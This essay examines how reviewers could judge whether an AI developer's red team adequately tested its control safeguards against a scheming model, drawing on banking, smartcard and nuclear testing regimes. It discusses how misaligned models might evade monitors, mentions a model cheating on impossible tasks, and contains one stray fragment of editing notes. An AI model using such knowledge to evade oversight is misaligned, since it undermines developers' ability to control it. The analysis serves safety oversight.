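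An AI reviewer with these powers could settle in advance many of the doubts about a developer's claim that its red team was strong enough. The developer would have to write down its standard for success, its restrictions on the team and the version of the system under test while it could still change them. The reviewer would need staff who understood the work well enough to object, which is why the European Commission wants test managers who can challenge the testers' proposals. An official who has approved a plan will also find it awkward to call it inadequate later. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test. For AI, one person could approve the plan and another could judge the final safety case.

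In CBEST, the testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of manipulating the exercise to get a better result. The Bank of England's examples include leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning the defenders, altering the final report and pressing the testers for a positive outcome. The bank being tested must in turn report misconduct by the testers to CREST. It must also give the regulator copies of the providers' draft and final documents on request.

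A similar duty might have helped METR when it could not tell whether Anthropic had pressured the five employees who changed their survey answers. Under a rule like CBEST's, red-teamers who felt pressured to soften a finding would have to say so, even if the reviewer didn't think to ask. Employees may be more reluctant than contractors to report their employer, so an internal red team would need some protection.

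The EU rules also keep the test secret from the defenders, because people who expect an attack are likely to be more alert than usual. The same is true of employees who review an AI monitor's alerts, so if they know when a control evaluation is running, their performance during it is weak evidence of how they perform in an ordinary week.

### What the bank must report

Within four weeks of the end of an EU test, the red team reports which of its agreed targets it reached. It has to describe the routes and techniques that worked and those that failed, any departures from the plan, and any help it was given during the test ("leg-ups"). The defenders then write their own account, listing the attack steps they detected, with log entries as proof. The two sides replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end.

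The list of failures matters even more for a control safety case than for a bank. An auditor could use descriptions of the failed routes to count the distinct ideas behind the software-maintenance company's 200 attempts, and use the defenders' logs to check whether a safeguard stopped each attack or the attacker made a mistake, which a success rate alone doesn't show.

After the reports, the bank submits a summary and a repair plan, which must give the root cause of each problem and name the people or departments responsible for fixing it. The authority issues an attestation that states how many days the active phase lasted, whether the testers were internal, which functions went untested, and which documents the authority examined. In CBEST, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. If an AI red team said it could probably have achieved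 a good deal more, the developer's safety case would be considerably weaker, even if none of the team's attacks had succeeded.

Much of this could transfer to AI with small changes, but the tests serve a different purpose. CBEST mainly produces a list of repairs, and the Bank of England does not treat it as a test that a firm passes or fails. If the attackers perform badly, the bank misses some repairs. But a developer with a control safety case benefits directly when attackers perform badly, because their failure is the evidence that the system is safe. Rules that are good enough for banks may therefore be too weak for AI.

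The testers also imitate different kinds of attacker. An EU test uses at least three attack scenarios, of which at most one may rest on a forward-looking, possibly fictional threat. The others must draw on what is known about real attackers. For a model that schemes with abilities no earlier model had, every scenario is forward-looking. The nearest equivalent in banking is the malicious employee. In his foreword to the CBEST guide, Andrew Nye of the Bank of England recommends simulating highly privileged insiders, because a firm may have fewer defences inside its network than at its edge. A misaligned model inside a company would start from a similar position. However, a red team can interview former fraudsters to learn how they operated, and it has no equivalent source for scheming models.

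### How certifiers score an attack

Makers of smartcards, payment chips and other security products often have them certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard. A laboratory looks for ways to break the product and scores how hard each one is. The score depends on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and opportunity (such as the number of samples) that the attack requires. The easiest attack that breaks the product determines its level of resistance.

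Smartcards have their own points table, set out in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The table scores each attack in two phases, identification and exploitation, and adds the points. Identification is the work of inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another card, and the method assumes that a different attacker does this with full instructions. An attack that takes a month to develop may therefore take only a day to repeat.

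In a presentation, Thiebeauld (2015) gave the following ratings to an attack that uses statistical analysis to extract a secret key from a chip. The points for time and expertise are the same in the 2024 table.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
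| Opportunity | Fewer than ten samples: 0 | Fewer than ten samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 17 + 9 = 26. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, gives the bands: 0 to 15 points earns no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 is Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 is Moderate, and 31 or more is High. If this is the easiest attack on the chip, the chip resists attackers of Moderate potential, so its maker could not have it certified as highly resistant.

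Six of the 26 points are for secrecy, because the attack requires "Critical" knowledge, which is design information that the maker protects closely. If somebody posted that information online, the score would fall to 20 and the chip's resistance rating would drop to Basic, even though the chip itself had not changed. A model that can read its company's code and internal messages may have obtained the equivalent information about its safeguards without any effort.

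The definitions of expertise would be useful for judging a red team. A "proficient" attacker can follow existing procedures and adjust the settings as a manual describes. An "expert" can devise new attacks, redesign existing attacks for a particular target, or carry out an attack that researchers have only just published. The table also has a higher level for attacks that need experts in several distinct fields. A red team that only ran published attacks with an automated tool would count as proficient by this standard, whatever its members' job titles. A developer that claims its team was expert should be able to show something the team invented.

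An attack's score can also fall over time. When laboratories first develop a new type of attack, its score includes points for the time and skill that took. Those points no longer count once certification bodies decide that the attack is mature, so a chip that earned a High rating when an attack was new may deserve a lower one a few years later. The EU's certification scheme maintains its own edition of the scoring method, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (16 December 2025). Scores for AI safeguards would need updating much more often.

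### Who checks the laboratory

A national certification body oversees the laboratory's work. Under the EU scheme, a national authority must also authorise a laboratory before it evaluates products at the highest assurance level. The laboratory must justify the points it gives each attack, and the product's developer may challenge them. If the three cannot agree, the certification body decides.

The Joint Interpretation Library also sets an expected workload of about three person-months for a competent laboratory to test a new chip from scratch at the highest level. A laboratory that departs from this figure has to explain why to the certification body. If the developer disputes a result and the laboratory runs extra tests, those tests must not replace other attacks in the plan. Without this rule, a developer could use up a laboratory's time by arguing about an attack that worked.

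Laboratories sometimes estimate how long a full attack would take without carrying it out. Under the official method, they may claim more than four months only if measurements or analysis support the figure, and intuition and lucky success do not count. They must also score how hard the attack would be for people outside the laboratory. If a laboratory has spent years building a tool that makes the attack easy, it cannot assume that everyone else has the tool.

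The general testing manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), requires evaluators to list the potential weaknesses they considered and record why they excluded any. They must document each penetration test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result. They must also report how much testing they did, so that other evaluators and the authorities can judge the effort. If a test shows that a suspected weakness does not exist, evaluators should find out whether their analysis was wrong or the developer's documents were wrong or incomplete.

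That last instruction would improve a control evaluation. When an attack fails, a red team tends to count this as a success for the safeguards and move on. If the team had good reason to expect the attack to work, it should first find out why it failed. The safeguard may be better than the team thought, but the team may also have misread the documentation or set up its hostile model badly, in which case the failure is not evidence for the safeguard.

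### What the points leave out

Attack scores apply only to attacks that someone has found. If a laboratory finds none, the certificate depends on the laboratory's skill and effort. The same problem applies to a control safety case, so attack scores alone cannot show that a red team was adequate. They are more useful when the team attacks deliberately weakened safeguards. The developer could report, for example, that the easiest successful attack with one monitor switched off needed two experts, four weeks and restricted documents. The reviewer could then consider that effort alongside the success rate.

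The smartcard points also assume that attackers have human limitations. Expertise earns points because few people have it and training them takes years. A model that already has the skill can use it without further training, in as many copies as the company runs. If a model had the skill to carry out the attack in the table and could read the restricted documents, removing the points for expertise and knowledge would lower the score by 13 points to 13, which earns no rating. This adaptation is invented, and the official method scores what an attack demands of outside attackers, but the drop shows how much of the chip's apparent resistance depends on the attacker being human.

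A regulator might respond by writing a new table for models, with points for things that are hard for them. METR's early 2026 results suggest that these could include stealth and anticipating an adversary. But smartcard certifiers set their points after years of evaluating real attacks, and nobody has a comparable record of models attacking safeguards. By the time certifiers had agreed on the points, the same things might be easy for newer models.

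Time limits also work differently. The Joint Interpretation Library treats an attack as impractical if it takes too long to be useful. A week-long attack is impractical if the card's owner reports it missing and the bank cancels its keys within days, but a year-long attack may still be worthwhile if the keys work across a whole system. For AI safeguards, the corresponding limit is how quickly someone notices and stops a suspicious model, which a developer can measure. An attack that needs ten days of unnoticed preparation is a poor one if employees read every alert within an hour.

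### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, tests the guards at nuclear power plants with force-on-force exercises. A mock adversary force attacks the plant and tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, and the guards have to stop it. Both sides simulate gunfire, and NRC inspectors watch. The NRC bases the attack on a "design basis threat", its description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, and keeps the details secret.

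In September 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that several weaknesses had made these exercises less useful. Plants used more guards than on a normal day. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and participants used rubber guns, which could not simulate real gunfire. A plant could therefore do well in an exercise and still be poorly defended. The NRC was also testing each plant only about once every eight years.

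Each of these complaints has a counterpart in AI. A developer might assign extra staff to read alerts during a control evaluation. Its red team might have no experience of attacking safeguards, or might use a weak AI attacker because the strong one was in use elsewhere. A reviewer can check for extra staff by comparing the rota for the test with the rota for an ordinary month, which takes about an hour and requires no technical skill.

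The NRC later moved to exercises every three years, with better-trained attackers and laser equipment to register hits. However, the nuclear industry chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. The GAO pointed out in 2004 that Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants to be tested. At those plants, Wackenhut's guards would look good if its attackers did badly. In 2005 Congress made the three-year cycle a legal requirement and instructed the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that might affect the results.

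Wackenhut's arrangement was a bad one even without proof that its attackers had held back, because anyone who saw that a plant had passed had to wonder how hard they had tried. The same doubt arises when the people who designed an AI developer's safeguards also lead the red team, and a similar one arises when a company tests a monitor with an attacker built from the same model.

When the GAO looked again in March 2006, it found that the exercises had improved. But at one exercise its staff watched, somebody had failed to protect information about the planned attack, which may have helped the guards. The GAO also criticised how the NRC had revised its design basis threat. The NRC had asked the industry for its views and then dropped some of its own staff's proposals, which made it look as if it had considered what plants could afford to defend against as well as what terrorists might do.

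A regulator could borrow the idea of a design basis threat for AI and specify the skills, tools, knowledge and permissions that a red team's hostile model must have. Every developer would then have to show that its safeguards could stop such a model. This would settle many arguments about whether an evaluation was too easy or too hard, which Soto's proposed green team would otherwise have to settle separately at each company. The GAO's criticism suggests that developers may comment on the specification but should not be able to veto it.

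The specification would be much harder to write than the nuclear one. Terrorists may surprise the NRC, but they have human limits, and intelligence agencies can study what earlier groups have done. An AI regulator would have to describe an attacker that might not exist until next year. It could set the requirements well above the current model's measured abilities to try to cover the next one. If it guessed too low, every developer would meet the standard, and every safety case would underestimate the attacker.

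### Too few testers to license

In nuclear security, the adversary force gets regular practice. The United States has more than 50 nuclear power plant sites, and testing each one every three years requires more than 15 exercises a year. Bank testers can apply what they learn at one bank to the next, and regulators help spread the lessons. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) collects findings from recent tests across the financial sector. A shared expert group keeps scoring consistent across smartcard laboratories.

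Few people have attacked an AI company's internal safeguards even once. If a regulator required a licence and, as in banking, five earlier assignments, almost no team would qualify, and the few that did could not serve every developer. If the requirement were low, a licence would reassure the public but give a reviewer little evidence of whether the team could find a serious hole. Existing licences are not much help either. CREST has an accreditation standard for threat-led penetration testing and an annex on AI-enabled penetration testing, but using AI to break into a company takes different skills from playing a misaligned model already deployed there.

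Licensing by demonstrated performance would suit a young field better. A candidate team would attack a standard set of safeguards containing planted weaknesses, and the regulator would record how many it found and how long it took. People from any background could apply. As few as ten weaknesses would be enough to exclude incompetent teams. The regulator would have to issue short-term licences and regularly replace the weaknesses so that candidates could not learn them from one another.

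The test would still only measure a team against weaknesses that people had thought of. A bank regulator can accept that limit more easily, because people also plan most of the attacks on banks. The licence could show that a team was among the best available, but in a control safety case the developer would still have to argue that the best available people were good enough for its model.

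## Access, independence and funding of reviewers

A bank's regulator can reject the bank's red team, approve the attack plan and ask for draft reports. Outsiders who review an AI developer mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, under a contract that the developer helped to write. That contract determines how much they can learn about the red team and how much of that they can share.

### What a reviewer should ask for

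text's absence of one, and there are no em dashes, fragments or punchy closing lines.
- The last sentence states a limit on the evidence, so it stays.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
If the company with the software-maintenance model asks a reviewer what to provide, the reviewer should first request the full log of the red team's attempts, including those that failed or that the team abandoned halfway. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists red-teaming transcripts and full reports of internal evaluations at the highest of its three levels of disclosure. The paper is about tests of what a model can do, so applying its list to a red team that attacks safeguards is an inference, though a small one.

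The log shows how many different ideas were behind the 200 failed attempts. Auditors could also ask for abandoned attempts. This suggestion is a further inference, but those attempts may be the most revealing part of the log. If the team dropped 15 promising attacks because a manager worried about disrupting other work, those attacks remain untested, and a count of completed attempts would leave them out.

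The reviewer also needs to know which AI models the team used and how it elicited their abilities. Charnock and colleagues include elicitation techniques even at their lowest level of disclosure, which requires only statements from the developer about its internal tests. At the highest level, the developer also describes its scaffolding. From these details, the reviewer can tell whether the team's hostile model was the strongest the company could produce or an older one with a simple prompt.

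A reviewer can ask for the red team's brief, rules, staffing and hours, since banking and smartcard schemes already require most of these. The brief and rules show which attacks the team was free to try. The reviewer should ask for timesheets or login records to check the hours, because team members may also have other jobs. Six specialists working full time for three months put in about 390 days, but only 78 if each gives the project one day a week.

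Interviews can fill gaps in the records. METR's proposed approach to investigating incidents includes interviewing employees as well as reading transcripts, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Red team members could tell the reviewer what they had wanted to try and whether they believed their own result. A case for keeping managers out of these interviews can be inferred from Anthropic's survey, in which five employees changed their answers after the company followed up.

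The reviewer should interview the whole team. If four members think the test was too short and each has a 50% chance of saying so, the reviewer will hear it from at least one of them 94% of the time. If fear of the consequences reduces each person's chance to 10%, the chance of hearing it from anyone falls to 34%.

To check the log, the reviewer needs a test environment to repeat some of the attempts. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same model so they can replicate results, and suggest monitored environments for testing safeguards. For a control safety case, it seems reasonable to also give the reviewer access to the red team's hostile model and a copy of the safeguards it attacked.

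Repeating a sample of the attempts shows whether the failures were generally real, but it is a poor way to find a few successes misrecorded as failures. If 10 of the 200 attempts had really succeeded, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 81% of the time. If only one had succeeded, the sample would include it 15% of the time, even though one success would be enough to contradict the company's claim. The reviewer should therefore have someone read all 200 records, then repeat the doubtful attempts along with a random sample.

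Reviewers could request the red team's computing budget and a history of changes to the safeguards, though both requests are inferences from how control evaluations work. If the budget covered exactly 200 runs, the team may have stopped with plenty of ideas left to try. The history matters because companies repair holes between rounds. Suppose the team beat the safeguards with ten attacks in the first round, the company fixed each hole, and the team then repeated the same ten attacks and failed. The clean record in the final round would show only that the repairs stop those ten attacks.

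### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of access: what an evaluator can do with the model, what information the developer provides, and how long the evaluator has. They propose three overall levels of access and match them to the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | When it might be suitable |
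|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the outputs | Statements about the tests, such as yes-or-no attestations | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also train the model further on chosen data and see some of its internal workings | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal workings and safety filters | Full reports, red-teaming transcripts and analyses of how well the safeguards work | A step change in capabilities, or a deployment decision that depends on the results |

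AL1 is almost useless for judging a red team. Charnock and colleagues' example of an attestation is OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The equivalent for a red team would be an assurance that the team was strong enough, which is the claim the reviewer is supposed to check. AL2 is better, since a description of the methods might reveal that the team tried only three approaches, but reviewers get the transcripts only at AL3.

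A red team's reviewer needs AL3's information much more than its model access. The reviewer can read a log of failed attacks without seeing the model's internal workings. With only black-box access, the reviewer could repeat an attack by sending queries to the hostile model that the team had already trained. To build a stronger attacker than the team's, the reviewer would need the further training that AL2 allows. A company that refuses to expose its model's internal workings can therefore still provide nearly everything on the list. For reviewing a red team, the three separate aspects are more useful than the combined levels.

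Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week each, although the EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. The tester in the earlier example, who needs six weeks on average to find a particular hole, would have a 15% chance of finding it in one week and a 49% chance in 20 business days.

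A longer test can delay a release, and its results may be out of date when they arrive. This is less of a problem for a reviewer of the red team, who can start reading the log while the team is still working and so needs less time at the end. Bank regulators already follow their tests in this way, from week to week.

### Rigour against security

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more access miss fewer dangerous abilities and are less likely to exaggerate the ones they find. Outsiders who can repeat a test also make it harder for a developer to report only its best runs, which should give regulators and the public more confidence in the results.

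Developers still have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who inspects a model's safety filters may learn how to get past them, and the evaluator's notes would help an attacker if they leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Someone with a version of the model that never refuses could misuse it. Supporting evaluators also takes employees' time, often just before a launch.

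Charnock and colleagues recommend many of the methods other industries use to reduce these risks. Developers can give evaluators accounts that expire, show them only the records they need, log every file they open, and provide supervised reading rooms. The model can stay on the developer's servers throughout, and one employee can handle all the evaluators' requests. Some newer tools would let outsiders run tests without seeing the developer's secrets, but these are still too slow and cumbersome for large computations.

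The experience of other industries suggests that wider access for outside reviewers can work. Bank examiners and drug inspectors also see material that could do great damage if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This is a weak argument, since a company that volunteers for a week of black-box testing has not shown that it could tolerate wider access.

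A red team's log also has to be kept from the model. The log describes the safeguards and attacks that nearly worked, so a misaligned model that read it would gain some of the knowledge that gave the red team its advantage. This could easily happen by accident. METR and Redwood left much of their analysis of the Hugging Face material to AI agents because there was too much to read. A reviewer who asked the company's newest model to summarise 200 attack transcripts would be showing them to the model under suspicion. It would be safer to use an older model that the company already trusts, on machines disconnected from the company's other systems.

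### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

Even a reviewer with excellent access may not be free to publish the findings. Reviewers' terms of engagement varied a good deal in 2026.

| Engagement | What the reviewers could see | What the company could do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, March | The unredacted report, a draft internal review of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact sensitive passages, or veto the whole review |
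| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw silently; it had no right to approve the public report |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) and METR as embedded evaluators at Anthropic, autumn | Access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic acknowledged that it had not settled the standards for reporting |
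| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI, autumn | OpenAI promised to follow Anthropic in widening access | Considerable control over what reaches the public, according to Tom's Guide |

METR did the March review under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic shared the documents with only a small group at METR. Before publication, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. Nothing else was cut, and METR had the right to tell readers where any cuts were. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact sensitive passages but not veto a review.

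The veto was less dangerous than it looks because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. For a later assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though Tom's Guide reports that METR approved the final text.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR removed the need for companies' approval. It sent each participant a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to comments. But a company could withdraw, without any public announcement, at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but readers cannot tell whether another company withdrew after seeing its private report.

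Letting companies withdraw silently could badly distort a survey of red teams. Suppose a reviewer examines the red teams of ten companies and finds four of them poor, and two of those four companies withdraw. The public report then covers eight red teams, two of them poor, so the share falls from 40% to 25% even though nothing in the report is false. The reviewer could prevent most of this by publishing the list of participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join. Silent withdrawal may be acceptable if it helps get a voluntary pilot started, but a regulator should not accept it from a company that is asking it to approve a safety case.

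### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. It named the consultancy Accenture as the first, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. METR received similar access in October.

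KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in widening outsiders' access. By 18 November, OpenAI had named four outside organisations for the first phase.

Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, quoted in Global Security Mag, compared METR's new access to seeing how someone arrived at an answer as well as reviewing the homework. Seeing the process is especially important when judging a red team, because strong and weak teams can both report that no attack succeeded. An embedded evaluator could watch the red team decide to stop, hear about ideas that were never logged, and notice if somebody warns the employees who read the monitor's alerts that a test is about to begin. A reviewer who arrives a month later would have to reconstruct all this from records and memories.

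Working alongside a red team for months also makes it harder to criticise. Jacob Krell, who doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer, pointed out that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. But large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate. Rotation would help Anthropic's evaluators stay willing to criticise the red team. Krell would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models grow more capable. For judging red teams, it matters at least as much whether any of the evaluators has attacked safeguards of this kind.

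### Who pays the reviewer

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Accenture was already an important business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt its AI model Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on it. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has since published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

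A reviewer that depends on its fee has a reason to be agreeable, because it wants the company to hire it again. A partner that sells services based on Claude, such as Accenture, also has a reason to want customers to trust Claude. A report that Anthropic's red team was ineffective might cost Accenture far more in lost sales than it earned from the review. Nobody has shown that this has influenced Accenture's judgement, but a favourable verdict would be open to the same doubt as the results of Wackenhut's mock attacks on plants that it also guarded.

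One argument for hiring Accenture is that it is a very large firm and could probably supply many more evaluators than a nonprofit, which would answer Krell's complaint about numbers. It could also keep Faculty's evaluators separate from the staff who sell Claude, as EU rules require of companies that provide both threat intelligence and testers to a bank. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but both groups would still have the same owner.

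The open letter is right about any reviewer whose favourable verdict would help get a safety case approved. A reviewer with a conflict of interest can still help find flaws.

An unpaid reviewer is not fully independent either, because they still need the company to grant access for the next review. METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. It offered companies silent exits and objected only to redactions it considered fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

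Much of this is ordinary editorial caution, but it would cause problems in a review of red teams. A suspicion that a team was weak is unflattering and hard to prove, so a rule against claims that are not solidly defensible would remove many of the judgements readers most need. Comparisons between teams would also be valuable, because there is no agreed standard for a good red team. If one company's team had 12 weeks and another's had eight days, readers should be able to see both figures.

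METR has still published unfavourable verdicts. In May, METR (2026) judged that the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. A reviewer can evidently criticise a company it has good relations with, though outsiders cannot tell how much criticism those relations prevent. A regulator could reduce both kinds of dependence by choosing the reviewer itself and paying it from a levy on all developers, so that the company had no say in whether the reviewer was hired again.

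### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Some of the alleged violations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the first author of the 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

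Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. In the longer post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

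Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get that access removed afterwards.

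OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of sensitive information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found a pattern of misconduct. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The letter asked OpenAI to honour its commitment to embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and support open discussion with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

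Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is very critical of the company but accepts that it might have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining. Both OpenAI and the two researchers say that contact with an outside evaluator had something to do with the decision to fire the three, but they disagree about whether anyone broke the rules.

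Even if OpenAI was justified, its other employees now have reason to be careful. A red team member who wants to tell METR that the team needed another month has to guess whether this is sensitive information, and the cautious choice is to say nothing. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that embedded evaluators can work only if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both executives and evaluators. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

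Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to work less with METR. METR and Redwood's findings about OpenAI's monitoring system appeared on 22 October, but the researchers had finished the work in August. OpenAI later named four organisations for embedded assessments, which is better evidence that it has not abandoned outside evaluation. Neither fact shows how freely OpenAI's employees talk to the evaluators.

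A company that wants credible interviews should agree the rules before they begin. It could give the red team and the reviewer the same written list of forbidden subjects and state that team members may discuss anything else about their work. It should send documents to the reviewer through an official channel, so that no employee has to decide alone what to redact. It should also promise to tell the reviewer if it dismisses or disciplines anyone the reviewer has interviewed. If the company refuses these terms, the reviewer should put little weight on interviews in which nobody complained.

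## What can be published without helping an attacker

After reading a red team's full log and interviewing its members, a reviewer must decide how much to publish. If the report gives only the verdict that the red team was adequate, readers have to take it on trust, but publishing all the evidence would also show attackers how the safeguards work, which attacks nearly succeeded and which ones nobody tried.

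### Who else reads the report

Those details could help a criminal or a state hacker who wants to steal a model or misuse a company's AI agents. Ordinary software companies have this problem too, and researchers who find a flaw usually keep it quiet until the company has had time to fix it. In a control safety case, the model is also a potential attacker. Developers train models on internet text, so a report published this year may be in next year's training data, and a model with web access could find it the same day.

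Either way, the red team would no longer know more than the attacker. Fixing a weakness before describing it helps, but the description may still help an attacker find similar ones.

METR's review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 ends with a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for to keep a document out of their training data. The string works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't stop a model from reading the page online.

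Most questions about whether a red team was adequate concern its members and their working conditions, and an attacker gains very little from knowing, for example, that six specialists worked for three months. Readers rarely need the steps of an attack to judge the team that found it. The hard cases are facts that would be useful to both readers and attackers, such as the list of attacks nobody tried.

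### METR's criteria for redactions

Redaction is the removal of sensitive passages from a document before publication. Anthropic removed five passages from its public report on Opus 4.6, and METR, which had read them, judged the removals by four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
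- Balance: whether the company had weighed its own legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels but noted that one of the four passages was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons". The distinction is useful because operational security covers a company's own defences, and protecting those will probably be the most common reason for redacting a report on a red team.

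On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and would tell the public little more about the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The year before, METR (2025) applied the same criteria to Anthropic's pilot report and also found the redactions justified on balance.

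Materiality is the most useful criterion for outsiders because it shows whether they are missing anything important. METR now puts a "redaction summary statement" at the top of some of its work. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. METR made a similar statement about OpenAI when it published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A company could also change its report after the reviewer has finished. In March, METR (2026) promised to update its review if changes in Anthropic's final public version materially affected METR's opinions.

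These criteria apply only to text that a company wrote and then removed. Anthropic also told METR things privately that were never in the report, and METR did not review whether each one belonged there. METR did publish some of them, including that an automated scan had failed on 4% of Anthropic's training environments. But a company that wants to hide its red team's restrictions can leave them out of the report, so that there is no redaction to judge. A reviewer should therefore apply the four criteria to every important fact it learned, from any source.

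### Public conclusions from private evidence

Even if every redaction is reasonable, readers may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Shlegeris provisionally calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean the term as an accusation. He asks whether the conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. Suppose a reviewer writes that a company refused four of its red team's requests. Readers cannot check the number, but they can draw their own conclusions from it. If the reviewer writes only that, based on private information, the rules looked fine, readers cannot assess that judgment for themselves.

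METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report contains an example of each. METR wanted to know whether the model wrote down its reasoning when it decided to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied privately that it generally did, so METR dropped the objection and published the answer. METR also wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped this objection too, but readers never learned the cause.

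Assessors also have secrets to protect. Shlegeris classifies METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitors as protecting the company's secrets, and tests of dangerous capabilities as protecting the assessor's. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, describes a "privacy problem" wherever one side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A review of a red team could easily involve both kinds of secret, because the company would hide how its monitors work and the reviewer would hide which weaknesses it had planted.

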